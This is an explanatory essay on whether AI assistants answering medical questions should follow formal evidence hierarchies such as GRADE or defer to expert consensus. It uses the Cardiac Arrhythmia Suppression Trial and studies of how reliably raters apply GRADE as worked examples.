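# Should AI Assistants Follow Formal Evidence Hierarchies When They Conflict with Expert Consensus?

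## How medicine ranks evidence, and what can conflict with the ranking

In evidence-based medicine, doctors and guideline writers base their decisions on the best available research and judge its quality by stated rules. The best-known tool for this is the evidence hierarchy, which ranks types of study by how well their design should protect against wrong conclusions about whether a treatment works. Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, rank near the top, while expert opinion ranks at the bottom or is left out. Often the ranking makes no practical difference because specialists have read the trials and agree with them. But sometimes trial results, specialists' opinions and the reports of patients who have had the treatment conflict.

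People now bring such questions to AI assistants, whose answers have to put something first. Whether an assistant leads with a trial result or with the specialists' guideline, it gives that source priority. Giving every view equal space is also a ranking, because it treats a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Even advising the user to see a doctor gives priority to one clinician's judgement. An assistant has such priorities whether a developer wrote them into its instructions or they came out of training unplanned. Which source should take priority in a conflict depends partly on what the formal ranking is, and the version professionals use today differs considerably from the familiar one.

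### The pyramid

The familiar hierarchy of medical evidence is a pyramid. Expert opinion is at the bottom, usually beside mechanistic evidence, which is evidence about how a treatment would produce its effect (for example, that a drug blocks an enzyme that drives the disease). Reports of single cases come next, followed by observational studies, which compare people who received different treatments that the researchers didn't assign. Randomised trials rank higher still, and systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the studies on one question by a stated method, are at the top. Blunt (2026), in *The Pyramid Schema*, counted 195 distinct hierarchies published since 1979. They vary in detail, but nearly all put trials above observational studies and observational studies above the rest.

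*How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* recounts that in 1972 the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained that many accepted practices had no randomised trials behind them. In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published the first recognisably modern ranking of evidence. It put randomised trials first, observational comparisons second, and clinical experience, descriptive studies and the verdicts of expert committees third. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University gave evidence-based medicine its name in 1991, and the movement's founding article followed in 1992. That article, quoted in *Expertise in evidence-based medicine*, played down intuition, "unsystematic clinical experience" and reasoning from the biology of a disease. Doctors could still consider experience and physiology, but the founders wanted them to stop treating these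 as enough on their own.

Blunt traced the earliest known evidence pyramid to Martin Mellish, who wrote an online course for medical students in Brooklyn and drew the pyramid for it in Microsoft Paint in about twenty minutes in the winter of 1996/7. Mellish told Blunt that the course needed simple rules of thumb for students with little time, and that nobody meant the pyramid as a defensible theory of medical evidence. Unlike most people who have since copied it, Mellish saw the lower layers as supporting the higher ones, because case reports and expert hunches supply the questions that trials test. Blunt thinks the pyramid set the movement back, and some philosophers object to any ranking by study design.

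Randomised trials still rank high for a good reason. People who take a treatment differ from people who do not. They may be richer, younger or less ill, and any of these differences could explain a better result. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured but not for the ones they have missed, and the distortion that remains is called residual confounding. For example, smoking causes pancreatic cancer, and smokers drank more coffee, heavy smokers most of all. Several observational studies therefore found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they developed the cancer, as if coffee were the cause. Assigning people to treatments at random breaks such links, including those nobody has thought of, because the groups then differ only by treatment and by chance, and chance differences shrink as the trial grows.

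Blinding guards against a different error, bias from people's expectations, by keeping patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received what. A doctor who knows that a patient is taking an extra drug is more likely to blame the drug for a headache, and a patient who expects to feel better may report feeling better. Blinding matters more for some outcomes than others, because an assessor's expectations can influence a pain score but can hardly affect a count of deaths.

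The 1979 ranking was based only on study design, and Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) called it too simple in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*. They asked whether a small, badly run trial or trials that contradict one another should still count as top-level evidence, and whether an observational study must always rank second, however convincing it is. They also wanted systematic reviews removed from the ranking, because a review is a way of gathering studies, and a flawless review may include excellent trials, poor ones or none.

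### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Atkins and colleagues helped build the replacement, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), now the most widely used system for rating medical evidence and the recommendations that follow from it. In 2025 Guyatt and many co-authors restated its essentials in seven *BMJ* papers under the name Core GRADE. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) has users start with a precise question that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Raters then judge all the studies on that question together, one outcome at a time, so a single drug can have high-certainty evidence on pain and very low-certainty evidence on survival.

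Certainty of evidence has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, and Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, give residual confounding as the reason. From there the raters move the level down for any of five problems:

- risk of bias, when the studies lacked safeguards such as concealed random assignment or blinding, or lost track of many participants;
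- imprecision, when the range of plausible effects is too wide to support a conclusion;
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question;
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished.

Publication bias can mislead even a careful review of trials. *Core GRADE 4* cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

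Raters can also move evidence up. They consider adding one level if well-conducted observational studies find that a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels for a fivefold change, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects so large. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which Guyatt and colleagues consider enough to raise the evidence one level. A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also raise the rating, though the coffee studies show why raters should hesitate. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists a third reason from the fuller version of GRADE, which applies when the remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

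So GRADE can accept strong evidence that doesn't come from randomised trials. Nobody has thought it worthwhile to run even a formal observational study of adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, because patients did so badly without it and do so much better with it. An assistant that told a user "no randomised trials support adrenaline" would be misapplying the 1979 ranking. Some harms can also be estimated without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 1.64 cases of serious bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 within thirty days. Those events almost never happen spontaneously in a given month, so the estimate is as trustworthy as one from a rigorous trial.

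GRADE also requires judgment. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, where users put questions to the developers, one reviewer described a single small trial whose rating seemed too high. The reply was that the final rating should match the raters' informed overall impression, and that if it doesn't, they have misapplied the rules. Two competent teams can therefore disagree, and an assistant cannot follow the hierarchy just by identifying the type of study it has found.

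### One rating, from numbers to words

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, work through a systematic review that compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The review's best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients on the reduced dose. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more.

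The raters first choose a threshold. They can use zero, to test for any effect at all, or the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would care about, assumed here to be 10 deaths per 1,000. Because the estimated reduction of 21 is more than 10, they test the claim that "the lower dose brings an important reduction in deaths". The evidence starts at high certainty. The interval includes reductions smaller than 10, so the true benefit might be trivial, and the raters lower the certainty by one level. The interval also extends to 36 more deaths, an important harm, so they lower it by another. The certainty is therefore low before they have looked for the other four problems. They would report that the lower dose *may* reduce deaths by an important amount.

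The choice of threshold can change a rating even when the data stay the same. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the best estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the smallest difference that matters to patients is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval exceeds the threshold and raters don't lower the rating. If it is 10, part of the interval is below the threshold and raters lower the rating by one level. The formal rating process therefore includes a judgement about what people value, before experts make any recommendation.

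### "No good evidence of benefit" and "good evidence of no benefit"

GRADE's standard wording for each level of certainty makes a distinction that everyday summaries of research often omit. The table follows the version in *Core GRADE 2* that uses the minimal important difference.

| Certainty | Best estimate is an important benefit | Best estimate is little or no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit | The treatment has little to no benefit |
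| Moderate | It likely has an important benefit | It likely has little to no benefit |
| Low | It may have an important benefit | It may have little to no benefit |
| Very low | Very uncertain whether it has a benefit | Very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

Two hypothetical treatments each have a best estimate of no change in deaths, and the minimal important difference is 10 per 1,000. For the first, the interval runs from 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 4 more. This rules out any worthwhile effect, and if the trials have no other faults, the right summary is the one in the top right-hand cell, that the treatment has little to no benefit. For the second, the interval runs from 60 fewer to 60 more, so the treatment might save many lives or cause many deaths, and the trials don't show which. A newspaper could report both as "no significant benefit found", but a patient deciding whether to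 stop treatment would need to know which result it was.

People often confuse a lack of evidence with evidence that a treatment doesn't work. Sceptics say that a treatment "doesn't work" when the studies are only few and small, and enthusiasts say that "the evidence isn't in yet" when large trials have found a treatment useless. Many conflicts between evidence and expert opinion rest on one of these errors, and an assistant that makes either one will get the rest of its answer wrong, whichever source it trusts most.

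### From certainty to recommendation

After rating the evidence, a guideline panel separately decides what to recommend. Andrews and colleagues (2013) define the strength of a recommendation as the panel's confidence that its good consequences outweigh the bad. A strong recommendation is appropriate when all or almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional one when their choices would differ. High certainty in the evidence does not guarantee a strong recommendation. For example, trials may show with high certainty that a chemotherapy drug adds a few weeks of life but causes severe side effects, and patients will still differ over whether to take it.

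Guyatt and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 7* that low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation "under all but special circumstances". Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) give an example of each of the five special circumstances in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*. The most intuitive is the threat of death. A panel strongly recommended amphotericin for a disseminated fungal infection because the patients may otherwise die, even though the drug is more toxic than the alternative and only low-quality evidence suggests that it saves more lives.

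In the other four, the panel relies on an imbalance between benefit and harm or cost. An injection behind the eye for cataract surgery has well-documented harms and uncertain advantages over anaesthetic drops, so a panel advised strongly against it. For one type of gastric lymphoma, antibiotics seem to work about as well as radiation or removal of the stomach and are plainly less harmful. Moderate to high-quality evidence shows that thyroid hormone brings no benefit that patients with a mildly underactive thyroid can feel, and the hormone may do some harm. Combining two kinds of blood thinner in patients with chronic coronary disease has uncertain benefits and may cause serious bleeding. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* offers one test for all five, which is whether the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong.

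Panels often make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence outside these five exceptions. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the main American heart and cancer societies, which label some of their recommendations "evidence-based" and others "consensus-based". In the heart guidelines, 504 recommendations rested on low-quality evidence. Of these, 232 were strong, and only 26 of the strong ones fitted an exception. In the cancer guidelines, 122 of 404 such recommendations were strong, and 40 of those fitted. When heart panels relied on low-quality evidence, they issued strong advice 58% of the time under the consensus label and 38% of the time without it. Of the strong consensus-based advice, 98% favoured doing something over holding back.

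These figures deserve some caution. The study judged the societies by GRADE's rules, which the societies had not adopted, and two of its authors had already argued in print against the consensus label. Some of the advice it counted as inappropriate also looks harmless, such as a strong recommendation to calculate and discuss a patient's individual risk before heart-valve surgery. Still, a strong recommendation from a respected society does not prove that strong evidence supports it.

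### Where experts and patients come in

The old pyramids ranked expert opinion as the weakest evidence, but GRADE's developers say it is not evidence at all. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019) separate an expert's opinion from the evidence the expert holds. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is offering evidence, while "Prostatectomy is effective" is an opinion that the 100 cases may or may not support. The expert's evidence can go through the same appraisal as any other. For a guideline on a rare and catastrophic clotting disorder, its developers sent experts a structured form asking how many patients they had seen and how large the effects of treatment had been. They pooled the replies and appraised them as they would a series of case reports, giving them a very low rating.

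Expert opinion is still needed to interpret the evidence. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) reject the split between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines because every guideline needs both. A panel has to agree on whether a trial's flaws are serious, whether results in younger patients apply to older ones, and whether a benefit is worth its burdens. They argue that evidence-based medicine is distinctive because it requires these judgements to be consistent with the underlying evidence. If they are right, a conflict between the hierarchy and the experts is usually a conflict between two groups of experts, one of which has shown how it reached its conclusions.

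Many guidelines do not explain why they label a recommendation expert opinion. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 2,390 recommendations, 907 of which the guideline writers had labelled expert opinion. For 91% of those, the writers gave no reason for the label. Where they did cite evidence, it often came from studies of a related question, and 40% of those studies were randomised trials. So "expert opinion" in a guideline may mean anything from a hunch to a sensible extrapolation from good data.

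"Consensus" is an equally loose term. Properly, expert consensus is broad agreement among people with recognised competence in the field, but the word is also used for two kinds of evidence of that agreement, survey results and the verdicts of guideline panels. In a survey, researchers ask many specialists separately what they believe. The results show how widely a view is held and how many dissent, but the respondents may not have read the latest trials, and the results depend heavily on whom the researchers count as a specialist. A guideline panel is a group of a dozen or two people, often convened by a professional society, who review the evidence together and vote. They have usually read more than the average specialist, but they are a small, selected group, and some may have financial ties to the treatment or careers built on it.

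The position of a government agency that issues health advice is distinct from expert consensus. Agencies often adopt what their expert advisers tell them, but they also answer to ministers and are constrained by budgets and the law. Their position can change after an election even if the evidence and the specialists' views do not. "Health authorities recommend it" and "specialists agree on it" are therefore separate claims, and an assistant needs separate support for each one it makes.

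Testimony is what patients, or others directly affected, report from their own experience. Schünemann and colleagues count patients among the experts and likewise separate the evidence they give from their opinions. A man who reports that screening found his prostate cancer and that he is alive ten years later has given evidence. If he adds that screening saved his life, he has given an opinion, since he cannot know how he would have fared without it. Most testimony mixes the two. Only patients have direct access to how bad their pain was or what living with a side effect is like for them, but each has a single case and nothing to compare it with when judging what caused a change. GRADE makes formal use of patients' reports of what they experienced, chiefly in deciding which outcomes matter and how large a difference is worth having.

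### The kinds of conflict

The sharpest conflict arises when good evidence counts against a practice that specialists favour. Suppose large, well-run trials show that a common operation works no better than a sham one, but surgeons still recommend it. This is a disagreement about fact, and the surgeons may be relying on memories of patients who would have recovered anyway. Or they may be right about a group of patients whom the trials left out. In GRADE's terms, that is an objection of indirectness, and researchers can check it.

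When experts strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, the studies leave open whether it works, and the experts advise using it anyway. This can look like a conflict between the experts and the studies, but the studies do not contradict the recommendation. The panel may have one of the five accepted reasons, clinical experience that it has not written down, or more confidence than is justified. "Specialists strongly recommend this" and "the evidence is of low certainty" can both be true. A user who hears only the first will be too sure that the treatment works, and one who hears only the second may wrongly conclude that it does not.

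Patients sometimes report things that trials did not measure. A trial may have followed people for twelve weeks and counted relapses, while patients describe exhaustion, or trouble stopping the drug after three years. The lack of trial data on withdrawal is not evidence that stopping the drug is harmless, just as a lack of evidence for a benefit is not evidence that there is none. But the patients' reports don't show how common the problem is, or whether the drug caused it in each case.

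Finally, official and professional bodies can disagree, as they have over vaccines. An assistant cannot simply "follow the experts" when an agency and a medical society give opposite advice. The two may have read different studies, or weighed the harms differently after reading the same ones, or one may have changed its advice for reasons unrelated to the research. An assistant can tell which of these happened only from the reasoning and evidence that each body has published.

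## The case for following the evidence ranking

An assistant could let the evidence ranking settle such conflicts. It would report what the best studies found and how certain the finding is, and would change that report only if specialists, officials or patients who disagreed could point to better evidence or a mistake in the rating. The argument for this policy is older than AI and was first used against relying on the opinions of senior doctors. A professor's opinion of a drug may be influenced by the company that funds the professor's research, or by twenty years of prescribing the drug, and a listener can't tell how much. When a profession agrees in advance on what counts as good evidence, money, reputation and habit have less influence on its conclusions, and anyone with the same studies can check how it reached them.

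David Sackett founded the McMaster department where evidence-based medicine took shape. In 2000, he wrote in the *BMJ* that an expert's prestige makes an opinion more persuasive than the science behind it warrants, and for that reason he stopped lecturing and writing on evidence-based medicine. Guyatt and the other developers of GRADE addressed the same concern with a procedure that has raters give a reason each time they raise or lower their rating of the evidence's certainty.

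In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) defends the part of the ranking that puts comparative studies above arguments from mechanism. Researchers seldom know every mechanism that a drug sets off, and the ones they do know can behave unexpectedly once a drug interferes with them. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Methodologists have also spent decades studying how comparative studies go wrong, while hardly anyone has done the same for reasoning from mechanisms.

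### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the lower chambers contract too early. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. By the 1980s drug companies had medicines that suppressed extra beats very well, so it seemed they would prevent sudden deaths.

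Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening heart rhythms and, at the doctor's discretion, for milder ones that caused symptoms. Many doctors prescribed them more widely. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey from before the trial, found that specialists at 65 university centres were more willing to treat patients without symptoms when the extra beats were more complex or the underlying heart disease was more severe. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reported manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

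There had been warnings. A 1983 systematic review found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. In 1980 the British cardiologist John Hampton had tested a related drug, lorcainide, in a trial he described for the James Lind Library in 2015. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Hampton's team attributed the difference to chance, several journals rejected the paper, and it wasn't published until 1993. But *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a 1990 article in the *American Journal of Cardiology*, reports that the manufacturers' records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger.

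The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a trial that measured deaths. It began in June 1987 at 27 centres and planned to enrol 4,400 people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms. Before random assignment, doctors tried the drugs on each patient and monitored the heart's rhythm with a portable recorder. The drugs suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 people who entered this phase. Only those 1,727 were then assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the theory that suppressing extra beats saves lives, because it tested the theory only in people whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed.

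In April 1989 the safety monitoring board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that the drugs were killing people. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final death count, given in the abstract on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) page, was slightly larger.

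| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

These figures amount to about one extra death for every 21 people treated for ten months. A cardiologist with twenty such patients would have seen perhaps two deaths instead of one, among people already at risk of dying, and the drugs would have appeared to be working on the recorder. Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about as common on placebo, so they would not have revealed the harm either. Even an able clinician had little chance of detecting it from experience. The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism of the harm was unknown.

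The trial's sponsors stopped the encainide and flecainide arms at once, and the FDA told doctors to keep the two drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias. The news was on the front page of the *New York Times* on 26 April, before any scientific report existed, and doctors had to advise frightened patients who knew as much as they did. Maloney records that the Ohio State Medical Association proposed an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform physicians before the public. The agencies believed that telling doctors first would have taken months and might have led to deaths. Sales of drugs in this class fell by 75%.

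The investigators carried on with a third drug, moricizine, in a trial called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they enrolled patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who had more to gain. CAST-II also stopped early, because too many people died in their first two weeks on moricizine. Over the longer term there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators called the treatment "not only ineffective but also harmful", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

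The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is uncertain. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States, more than the country lost in action in the whole Vietnam War. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared sales with national death rates from coronary disease. The death rate fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, even while the drugs were popular, and they concluded that as few as 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible in the data. If all 200,000 users had run the extra risk measured in the trial, the drugs would have killed nearly 10,000 of them in ten months, but many were taking the drugs for other rhythm disorders, where the risk was unknown. The estimate of tens of thousands looks too high for these two drugs, though the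 case for believing the trial doesn't depend on it.

### What the trial does for the argument

Howick uses the episode to show that a well-controlled study can overturn a persuasive mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts a different history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who denies that cardiologists ever agreed. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide whether companies had to show that a new drug prevented deaths or only that it suppressed extra beats. The cardiologist who led the panel had support from several companies and, in Holman's account, repeatedly headed off criticism of the theory. The panel decided that showing suppression was enough. Afterwards,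 companies published the same favourable studies several times and paid sympathetic researchers to teach other doctors.

If Holman is right, the trial is a better example of the founders' worry that doctors can mistake a well-funded opinion for the settled view of their field, and a poor example of evidence defeating a real consensus. But it also exposes a weakness in the ranking. Encainide and flecainide had been through clinical trials, which might have satisfied a reader who looked only at study design, but those trials had measured heart tracings instead of survival. GRADE deals with this through indirectness, because a better tracing is only a stand-in for the survival that patients want. Still, raters can appraise only the studies that somebody has chosen to run and publish, and here companies influenced that choice.

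Hampton's experience with lorcainide is also awkward because the team ignored nine deaths partly out of respect for the rules. Good practice then, as now, was to treat an unplanned result as a hypothesis for another study. Hampton later thought that strict adherence to the protocol may have blinded the team. The rule was sensible, since unplanned comparisons often mislead, but it required further testing of the deaths and did not justify forgetting them.

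Arguing from past reversals can also be circular. Trials have overturned other kinds of evidence many times, but that shows the trials were right only if one already trusts trials more. Howick admits this and asks for independent reasons to trust them. Research on hormone replacement therapy provides one. Observational studies seemed to show that it protected women from heart disease, but a large randomised trial in 2002 suggested the opposite. In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones don't prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in ways the researchers had not accounted for. For the heart drugs, the independent reasons are that patients were assigned to them at random, that a death is hard to misjudge, and that a third drug also did harm in a new trial.

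### Why an assistant might need the rule more than a doctor does

An assistant asked about encainide in 1988 could have answered truthfully that many cardiologists prescribed it. If it had followed the evidence ranking, it would have said that trials had shown the drug reduced extra heartbeats, but no trial had shown that it prolonged life. The assistant could not have predicted that the drug would increase deaths. But a patient with no symptoms would have learned that the promised benefit was unproven, and could have asked the doctor about it.

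An assistant answers far more people than any doctor treats, so a recurring error does more damage. A written rule makes such errors easier to find. Auditors could collect a thousand answers about common treatments, compare each with the published GRADE rating, and count how often the assistant wrote "works" where the rating supports only "may work". An instruction to use good judgement is much harder to audit, because reasonable people will disagree about which answers break it.

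Following the ranking also makes an assistant harder to pressure. Users insist that they are right, sometimes citing their credentials, and hospitals, companies and governments have reasons to want particular answers. Under the ranking, the assistant should change its assessment when someone produces a better study or shows that a rating is wrong, not when someone repeats a claim or has a senior position. A developer who wanted to favour a sponsor's drug would have to depart from ratings that outsiders can look up.

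All of this assumes that competent people applying the rule get similar results, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently rate the evidence in three systematic reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. For overall certainty, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fracture. In the third review, on torn shoulder tendons, kappa could not be calculated because one rater gave every outcome the same overall rating, but the pair agreed 58% of the time.

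In two of the three reviews, the raters largely agreed on whether studies were consistent with one another (kappas of 0.84 and 0.79). In all three, they agreed little on precision (kappas around 0.2), because they often had no pooled estimate and no agreed threshold for an effect worth having. Under Core GRADE, raters now set that threshold first, which should help. The study was also small, and all three reviews came from one research centre.

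GRADE's own developers got better results. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, trained raters and then had them judge the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then by the GRADE steps. The raters agreed more when they used the steps, and students of research methods did about as well as members of the GRADE group. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.75 across three pairs of raters, though it was only 0.5 for one pair.

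Defenders of the ranking can fairly reply that unaided experts disagree too, and that GRADE at least shows where raters disagree. If one rater lowers the certainty for imprecision and another doesn't, they can argue about the threshold, whereas two specialists with different hunches have less to go on. But the figures limit what auditors can infer from a small difference. An assistant one level away from a published rating may be no further off than a second human team would have been, so auditors would do better to look for large or one-sided departures.

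Some of the people who built these methods doubt that AI can apply them alone. *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI* (Post, Connor and colleagues, 2026), which Guyatt co-wrote, says that AI may label a study "randomised" without assessing its methods, or report a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. Wolters Kluwer published the page to promote UpToDate Expert AI, a product for clinicians, and it includes no test results. Members of the Core GRADE team, who had no product to promote, made a similar point for the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care. They expect language models to speed up technical parts of the rating but think the models cannot yet replace the deliberation it requires. Cochrane's *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* acknowledges that chatbots make health information easier to reach but objects that they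 work by prediction, without real understanding. Cochrane also has a stake in the matter, because it produces systematic reviews.

These statements support a modest version of the policy, though none is an argument against the ranking itself. The assistant would report ratings published by human teams and, where there are none, mark its own appraisal as provisional.

### When the certainty is low

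GRADE's developers never meant a certainty rating to settle whether a patient should take a drug, and they left recommendations to a separate step. Critics see this as a serious gap, since patients told that the evidence is of low certainty still have to decide, and doctors and patients face many questions for which no good trials exist. Guyatt says in the Wolters Kluwer article that "Evidence alone is never sufficient to make a clinical decision", because somebody has to weigh benefits against risks, costs and inconvenience in light of the patient's values.

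So when certainty is low, an assistant that follows the ranking properly still gives the best estimate and its range, says what the relevant panel recommends and why, and helps the user think about what matters to them. This answers the objection, but it limits the ranking's role. The assistant can use the ranking to decide what to say about a treatment's effects, but its advice on what to do must come partly from other people's judgement, and the ranking is little help in choosing whose judgement to use.

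A rule that favours trials can also serve people who want to dismiss a sound conclusion. Nobody has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, which would have been convenient for cigarette makers, whose strategy, according to Leefmann, was to stress scientific uncertainty. Critics of vaccines use demands for new placebo trials in a similar way. But the ranking doesn't justify dismissing the evidence on smoking. GRADE raises observational evidence by two levels for a fivefold change in risk, and smoking increases the risk of lung cancer by far more than that. Howick holds that governments should have acted on the early comparative studies of smoking decades sooner, without waiting for anyone to work out the mechanism.

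People who abuse the evidence ranking usually apply it to only one side. Someone who rejects every observational study of a vaccine's benefits may accept a handful of case reports as proof that it does harm. An assistant can expose this double standard by assessing the certainty of both claims in the same way.

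## The case for deferring to expert consensus

An assistant could instead report what specialists broadly agree on, even when its own reading of the studies points the other way. Defenders of this policy rely on the combined knowledge of a field, not the judgment of one expert. Specialists have usually read the trials that an outsider finds in a search. They also know which trial recruited the wrong patients, which laboratory result nobody could repeat, which promising drug failed without anyone writing it up, and what happens to patients after a trial stops following them. When they broadly agree, they have already taken the trials into account, so someone who overrules them because of one highly ranked trial counts that trial twice and ignores the rest of what they know.

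If an assistant finds a large randomised trial that seems to contradict the specialists, they probably know about it and have a reason to discount it that the assistant hasn't found, because specialists seldom miss a large trial in their own field. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2025) argues more generally that laypeople who think they have caught experts in an error should usually conclude that the error is their own. Outsiders do sometimes spot real flaws, but Levy says they should be "very, very slow" to think they have, and should never decide it without help from people with the relevant expertise.

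### How a novice can choose between experts

Experts often contradict one another, and then a person who wants to defer has to choose. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could do this rationally. Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging the experts. Five kinds of evidence may still help:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
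- the number of other experts who agree with each;
- other experts' assessments of their competence, including degrees and professional qualifications;
- signs that an expert has an interest in one answer;
- each expert's record of being right.

A novice can't check most of the premises in a technical argument, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debating. Experts' interests are easier to discover and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

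Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Medicine offers fewer such tests, because patients who recover can't tell whether they would have recovered without treatment.

### When agreement is informative

Counting experts looks like the simplest of the five methods, but Goldman shows with a little probability theory that it can mislead. Let H be a claim and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's opinion depends on this ratio:

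P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by a second ratio, which takes X's belief as given:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

Suppose X would accept the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so if X accepts the claim, a novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. If Y also accepts it, and is equally reliable and judges separately, the second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X says, both of Y's probabilities are 1, the second ratio is 1, and confidence stays at 80%, even with a thousand more such followers. The second ratio is still 1 if Y adopts X's beliefs only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely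 to adopt true and false ones.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. The second expert can meet that condition by running a separate experiment or by checking the first expert's reasoning for faults the first overlooked. Experts in one field usually share teachers and influences, so they are rarely fully independent. A small group whose members reached their view separately can therefore provide stronger evidence than a much larger group whose members copied theirs.

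Others have added conditions. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that trust in science should rest on the criticism its claims have survived, and that the critics should be diverse because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the assumptions they share. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, in *Social Empiricism* (2001), denies that agreement is valuable in itself. Scientists can converge because of prestige or funding, and Solomon thinks they should converge only when one theory has all the empirical successes. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers considers a claim safe from being overturned when at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact, provided that they form a large, international and varied community.

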